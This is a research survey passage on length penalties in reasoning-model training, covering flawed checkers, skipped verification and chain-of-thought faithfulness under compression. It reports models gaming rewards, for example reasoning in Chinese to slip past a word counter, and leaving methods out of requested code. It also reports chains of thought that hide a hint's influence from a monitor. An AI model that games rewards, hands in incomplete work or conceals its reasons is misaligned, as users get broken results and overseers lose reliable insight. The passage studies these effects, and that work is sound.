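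### Whether a call was worth its price

A count of calls doesn't show which ones were unnecessary. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) uses GPT-5 Nano to label each call and penalizes only those that a competent model wouldn't have needed, with a weight of 0.5. Necessary calls aren't penalized even when the answer is wrong, so the penalty gives the model being trained no reason to skip them. But GPT-5 Nano is given only the question, the tool and the tool's input, so it can label a calculator call unnecessary even when the model being trained would get the sum wrong without it.

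Interruptions to the user are another cost. *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark for agents, scores a successful attempt as

$$U = e^{-(a\,e_{\text{tool}} + b\,e_{\text{turn}})},$$

where $e_{\text{tool}}$ and $e_{\text{turn}}$ count the tool calls and messages to the user beyond what the task needs. The weights $a$ and $b$ come from people's choices between pairs of successful attempts, so a failed attempt can't score well by being quick. These weights reflect how burdensome people find the extra effort, which may differ from what it costs in money.

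Most of these designs count calls without considering how much compute each one takes. In *Translate-R1*, each call goes to a translator with 122 billion parameters, about 30 times as many as the model being trained, while a call to a calculator takes almost no compute. If a penalty ignores this difference, the model can learn to replace a calculator call with hundreds of tokens of written arithmetic, which OTC doesn't penalize. On the search tasks, OTC's responses became shorter as calls fell, so the model wasn't simply replacing searches with text. *ToolSciVer* guards against such substitution with a separate length penalty, but it applies only to responses above a threshold.

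## Shortcuts that a correct-only penalty still rewards

A correct-only penalty depends on whether the checker accepts the answer and how much text the counter records. A model can raise its reward by exploiting gaps in either measurement. It can reach accepted answers through bad reasoning, move work into text that the counter misses, or skip verification steps that the checker doesn't test for. Researchers have observed a form of each shortcut, though not always under a correct-only penalty, and the evidence of serious harm is limited.

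### When the checker is wrong

While preparing Kimi k1.5, Moonshot found that some complex problems have simple answers that a model can reach through incorrect reasoning. A correct-only penalty counts such a response as correct and rewards it more the shorter it is.

The Kimi Team therefore removed multiple-choice, true-or-false and proof questions from the training set. For general questions, they also had a model guess the answer eight times without a chain of thought, and dropped the question if any guess was right. This filter removes 90% of questions that the model has a 25% chance of guessing on each try, but only 15% of those where the chance is 2%, so some lucky answers will remain.

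Checkers also make mistakes. A simple text comparison, for example, would treat $a^2-4$ and $(a+2)(a-2)$ as different, although they are equal. Moonshot trained two models to judge whether a response matched the reference answer, one that answered directly and one that reasoned first. In manual spot checks, the first was right about 84.4% of the time and the second about 98.5%. Moonshot used the second for training.

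Those figures don't show how many of the errors were wrong answers accepted as right. Suppose each checker errs equally often on right and wrong answers. The table applies this assumption to the earlier hard open question, where 10,000 tokens of thinking raise the chance of a right answer from 2% to 40%. The penalty is 0.05 per thousand tokens and applies only to accepted answers.

| Checker accuracy | Average reward for guessing at once | Average reward after 10,000 tokens |
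|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 98.5% | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| 84.4% | 0.17 | 0.22 |

With the weaker checker, guessing earns most of its reward from wrong answers that the checker accepts. Thinking still earns slightly more in this example, but if 10,000 tokens of thinking raised the chance of a right answer to only 25% instead of 40%, guessing would earn more. With the better checker, thinking would earn more than guessing until that chance fell to about 6%.

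Random errors like these reward any short answer. A checker that consistently accepts a particular kind of wrong answer could do more damage, because the model could learn to produce that kind and the length term would favor its shortest version. Moonshot's spot checks do not show that this happens.

Tests for programming problems can also pass wrong answers. Moonshot generated tests automatically and kept a test only if at least 7 of 10 known solutions agreed on its result. It kept a problem only if at least 9 of 10 known solutions passed all its tests. These rules help to avoid tests that reject correct programs, but they don't measure how many incorrect programs pass. A program that skips an untested special case would get full credit, and the model would use fewer tokens by not thinking about that case.

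### Work that the counter misses

The clearest example of uncounted work comes from a penalty on the number of words. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by MacDermott and colleagues in which models under such a penalty learned to reason in Chinese. Chinese normally has no spaces between words, so the models presumably avoided the penalty because the counter split text at spaces and recorded a long passage as a few words. Applying the penalty only to correct answers would not have fixed this, because the fault was in the counter.

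Counting tokens removes that loophole but leaves others. If a developer counts only the chain of thought, the model can move its working into the final answer. Arora and Zanette avoid this by counting the whole response. In one of their examples, the model was asked for 1 + 1. Before training, it wrote more than a page, including remarks on Boolean algebra and the Peano axioms. After training at $\alpha = 0.4$, it wrote three sentences of reasoning and then repeated the same steps in its final answer, where a penalty on the chain of thought alone would not have applied.

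A model with tools could also move work into code or search queries if the length penalty doesn't count them. These examples don't show a model learning to move work into tools or the final answer to avoid a length penalty, though both are plausible.

### Fewer checks, and where they are missed

A model can raise its reward by skipping a useful check. Suppose it is right 95% of the time after 3,000 tokens, and another 1,000 tokens of checking would raise this to 97%. With a correct-only penalty of 0.05 per thousand tokens, the average reward is $0.95 \times 0.85 = 0.81$ without the check and $0.97 \times 0.80 = 0.78$ with it. Training would favor skipping the check, although it prevents two out of every five errors. If the model checks something the grader never tests, such as whether an intermediate step is valid, the check earns no reward.

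Models check their work less under this kind of penalty. At $\alpha = 0.4$, Arora and Zanette found that backtracking, where a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another, fell from 19.1 to 6.4 instances per response on MATH500, and verification fell from 4.6 to 1.2. Much of this drop comes from writing less, since their larger model's responses shrank to a little over 40% of their original length at that setting. But verification fell to 26% of its original level, so it probably became rarer relative to length too.

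In early 2026, two researchers looked for side effects of this reward outside mathematics. They trained two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B, with Arora and Zanette's formula and did not divide advantages by the standard deviation. They trained Qwen3-4B on about 2,400 of the same mathematics problems, and most of their comparisons used models trained for 100 steps.

They saw no collapse, and Qwen3-4B kept its accuracy on AIME 2025, although they tested each checkpoint with only one attempt per question. Lee and colleagues' runs did collapse, and this difference fits the view that GRPO's division is a large part of the problem. But Lee and colleagues also trained for longer, at 1,200 steps, which could explain the difference instead.

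In one of the new tests, Qwen3-4B had to count the spelling mistakes in a text of about 2,500 tokens that contained only one, "independant". The original model recited and checked each word, and was right 94% of the time. After training at $\alpha = 0.4$, its accuracy fell to 84%. In half of its failures, the trained model went through the text paragraph by paragraph and reported no mistakes.

With 100 attempts per model, a 10-point drop is unlikely to be chance, but the test used only one text with one mistake. The trained model could still do the task properly, and it went back to checking individual words when the researchers told it to think step by step. Without that instruction, it had chosen the quicker method at the start of its chain of thought, so the penalty affected its choice of strategy as well as when it stopped.

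In a second test, the model had to turn a class method into a separate function, update any code that used it, and return the complete result. The researchers focused on two tasks where accuracy had dropped sharply in their most compressed model, trained for 100 steps at $\alpha = 0.4$ and then 60 more at 0.6.

This model wrote the new function correctly and began copying out the class. It often stopped just before the place where the old method had been, leaving out all the methods after it, none of which needed changing. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later method did need an edit, performance fully recovered.

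They describe this as a mild form of laziness because the model completed the essential part of the task. That seems too generous from a user's point of view, since the user asked for complete code and a program with missing methods may not run. Another language model that read the chain of thought could not detect that the omission was coming.

The reward did not directly reinforce either shortcut, because all the training problems were mathematics. Training probably reinforced skipping work where that was usually safe, and the model then skipped work on tasks where it was not. A better mathematics checker would not fix this. A developer would need to train on tasks where thoroughness matters and check the answers for completeness.

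Other changes were smaller. On 2,500 requests involving fraud or deception, three models gave more short, flat refusals and fewer with an explanation. Their compliance rates changed little, and in no consistent direction. On 100 ordinary chat prompts, a language model judge compared Qwen3-4B trained with and without the penalty and found almost no difference in confident errors, confused reasoning, tone or amount of information. A sample of 100 would reveal a large decline in quality but could easily miss a small one.

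The researchers also used the word "wait" as a rough indicator of backtracking. It became rarer per token during mathematics training, so shorter responses alone don't explain the decline. The longest correct response to a question tended to use the word more often per token than the shortest correct one, which explains why a length penalty would discourage it.

On multiple-choice questions with a planted hint, however, the penalized model backtracked about as often per token as a model trained without the penalty. In short responses, it backtracked more often than the original model, possibly because the original model gave short responses mainly to easy questions, while the penalized model also gave them to harder ones. Counts of backtracking are therefore a poor measure of how careful a model is unless the questions are comparable.

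### Do shorter chains of thought still name what influenced the answer?

Checking only the final answer also doesn't test whether the chain of thought gives the real reason for that answer. Researchers often test this by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model switches to A, an honest account of its reasoning should mention the hint's influence.

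Models often fail this test even without a length penalty. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic trained an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with rewards based only on outcomes. The model disclosed such influences more often at first, but the rate leveled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

Arora and Zanette searched responses for words from the hint and found that their penalty made mentions rarer.

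| Model | Rate of mentioning the hint |
|---|---|
| Before training | 62.2% |
| $\alpha = 0.05$ | 58.3% |
| $\alpha = 0.1$ | 48.0% |
| $\alpha = 0.2$ | 51.8% |
| $\alpha = 0.4$ | 51.5% |
| Ordinary instruction-following model | 30.1% |

The two researchers found the opposite with a stricter definition. They looked only at questions where the hint had changed the model's answer, and used a language model to judge whether the chain of thought gave the hint as a reason for the answer. Suppose a model writes that the professor favors A but that it should work the problem out independently, and then answers A. A word search counts this as a mention, but the judge counts it as a failure to disclose because the model presents the answer as its own work.

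They applied both methods to Arora and Zanette's trained models. When they searched for mentions of the hint, they reproduced the original results within the margin of error for all but one model. When they used the judge, disclosure rose as the penalty became stronger. It also rose in the two models they had trained themselves. Both findings can be right, because the penalty seems to remove many passing mentions of the hint while making models more likely to say that they relied on it.

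The rates were also quite different depending on whether the hint appeared at the start, middle or end of the prompt, and the researchers had to try several positions to reproduce Arora and Zanette's figures. For most of their own tests, the researchers put the hint in the middle, partly because hints there changed the most answers. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare, even when the studies use the same hint.

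Shorter responses might be the kind that disclose the hint more often even without this training, so the researchers estimated how much of the rise this could explain. They measured how often the original Qwen3-4B disclosed the hint at each response length, then calculated what its overall rate would be if its responses had the same lengths as the trained model's.

To illustrate the calculation, suppose the original model discloses the hint in 30% of short responses and 20% of long ones, and writes equally many of each, so its overall rate is 25%. If the trained model writes short responses 90% of the time, the change in length alone would raise the rate to 29%. If the actual rate is 35%, the change in length doesn't explain 6 of the 10 points, or 60% of the rise. For the most strongly penalized model, the researchers estimated this unexplained share at about 59%.

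This doesn't show that the penalty made the model more honest. Each rate covers only the questions on which that model followed the hint, and the original and trained models may have followed it on different questions. Citing the hint is also a very short way to justify an answer. A model that has stopped working out its own solution may have little else to cite, so it could disclose the hint more often while reasoning less.

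A follow-up test gives some evidence of a real change in how the penalized model reports its use of hints. The researchers asked each model whether the hint had significantly influenced its choice, then asked the reverse question to cancel out any general tendency to answer yes. When its chain of thought had mentioned the hint, the penalized model was more likely to report relying on it. This was still true when it read the original model's chain of thought instead of its own, so differences in the text don't fully explain the result.

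### Evidence from stronger compression

Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared three kinds of length pressure on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. ThinkPrune cuts responses off at a fixed limit, which makes it a correct-only penalty. L1 puts a target length in the prompt and penalizes any deviation from it, whether or not the answer is right. The third method is Moonshot's length reward. They trained each model with each method on mathematics, producing nine trained models. They tested each L1 model with three target lengths, for 15 settings in total.

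One test used medical questions with a misleading remark, such as a claim that most colleagues favor a particular wrong answer. A separate language model read only the chain of thought and judged whether the remark had influenced the answer. Its judgments were scored from 0 to 1, and a high score required both few missed cases and few false alarms. In most settings, the score fell by 0.1 or less. With L1's shortest target, 512 tokens, it fell by more than 0.2 on all three models, including from 0.87 to 0.62 on Qwen3-4B.

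Responses stopped showing the hint's influence in two ways. With the shortest target, the judge found that Qwen3-8B did not mention the hint in 40% of the responses that followed it, compared with 6% before training. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the hint but presented it as agreeing with its own medical argument, and such cases rose from 11% to 37%. A search for words from the hint would count these cases as mentions, although they conceal the reason for the answer.

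These results conflict with the two researchers' finding that disclosure rose, but the worst results came from L1, which applies its penalty to wrong answers too. The type of hint and the scoring method also differed. Across all settings, the score fell more when training had shortened the chain of thought by a larger proportion, and this proportion predicted the drop better than the chain's absolute length did. Signs that a model was adapting its answer to a user's opinions persisted much better, and their scores fell by at most 0.08 even when responses were up to 70% shorter.

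Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tested whether a model's chain of thought helps another model predict the first model's answers to similar questions. They measured the gain in accuracy as a share of the largest possible gain, so a rise from 70% to 80% counts as 33% (10 of a possible 30 points). This gain fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings.

The main cause was that the models had become less consistent, not that their chains of thought left out more. In one task, Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes from patient records. Before training, it answered yes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and no for 99% of the others. After L1 training and with a 1,000-token target, it answered yes in 91% of attempts for patients with diabetic levels, about half for those just below the diabetic range, and a quarter for those with normal levels. It still named glucose as the main factor, but its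 answers followed glucose less reliably.

ThinkPrune shortened responses by 42% on Qwen3-8B and 29% on Olmo3-7B without reducing the gain on either model, which is encouraging for correct-only penalties. But Moonshot's reward also preserved the gain on Qwen3-8B while shortening responses by 65%, so the treatment of wrong answers doesn't explain the whole pattern.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence about a penalty that depends on correctness in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model, with a length penalty that applies only when every response in a group is right. Another language model then rated each chain of thought from 0 to 4 on coverage, meaning whether it contained all the reasoning needed to reach the answer, and on legibility. The final score is the geometric mean of the two, so a response with coverage of 3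 and legibility of 4 scores 3.46.

| Test | Before | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 3.794 | 3.617 | 3.480 |
| AIME | 3.869 | 3.734 | 3.628 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.958 | 3.910 | 3.872 |

The declines were modest, but they appeared on all three tests and continued throughout training. Restricting the penalty to questions that the model reliably solves therefore did not protect the explanation. When every answer in a group is right, no omission has led to a wrong answer, so the reward treats a redundant step the same as one that a reader needs.

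The largest decline may overstate the effect, because the researchers trained on GPQA-main, which includes the GPQA-Diamond questions. Unless they removed the overlap, the model may have learned to answer some of those questions with less reasoning. The ratings also come from a language model, and a lower rating doesn't measure how much misbehavior a monitor would miss.

Anwar and colleagues then tried to restore the lost detail with a second round of training. For a question $q$, the reward for chain of thought $z_i$ and the output $o_i$ that follows it is

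$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log \pi(o_i \mid q, z_i) - \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \pi(o_i \mid q, z_k)\right)\right],$$

where $|o_i|$ is the length of the output and $n$ is the number of responses in the group. The reward is positive when a chain of thought makes its own output more likely than the group's chains of thought do on average. If the output would be equally likely after any of them, the reward is zero, because the chain of thought reveals nothing specific about it. The training concentrates on the least informative responses, and a further constraint discourages the model from changing which outputs follow a given chain of thought.

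Starting from the model trained for 200 steps, this recovered 56% of the lost score on GPQA-Diamond while keeping 80% of the token savings. On AIME, it recovered only 24% and kept 73% of the savings. So some of the text the length penalty had removed was useful to a reader, even though the model could reach the right answer without it.
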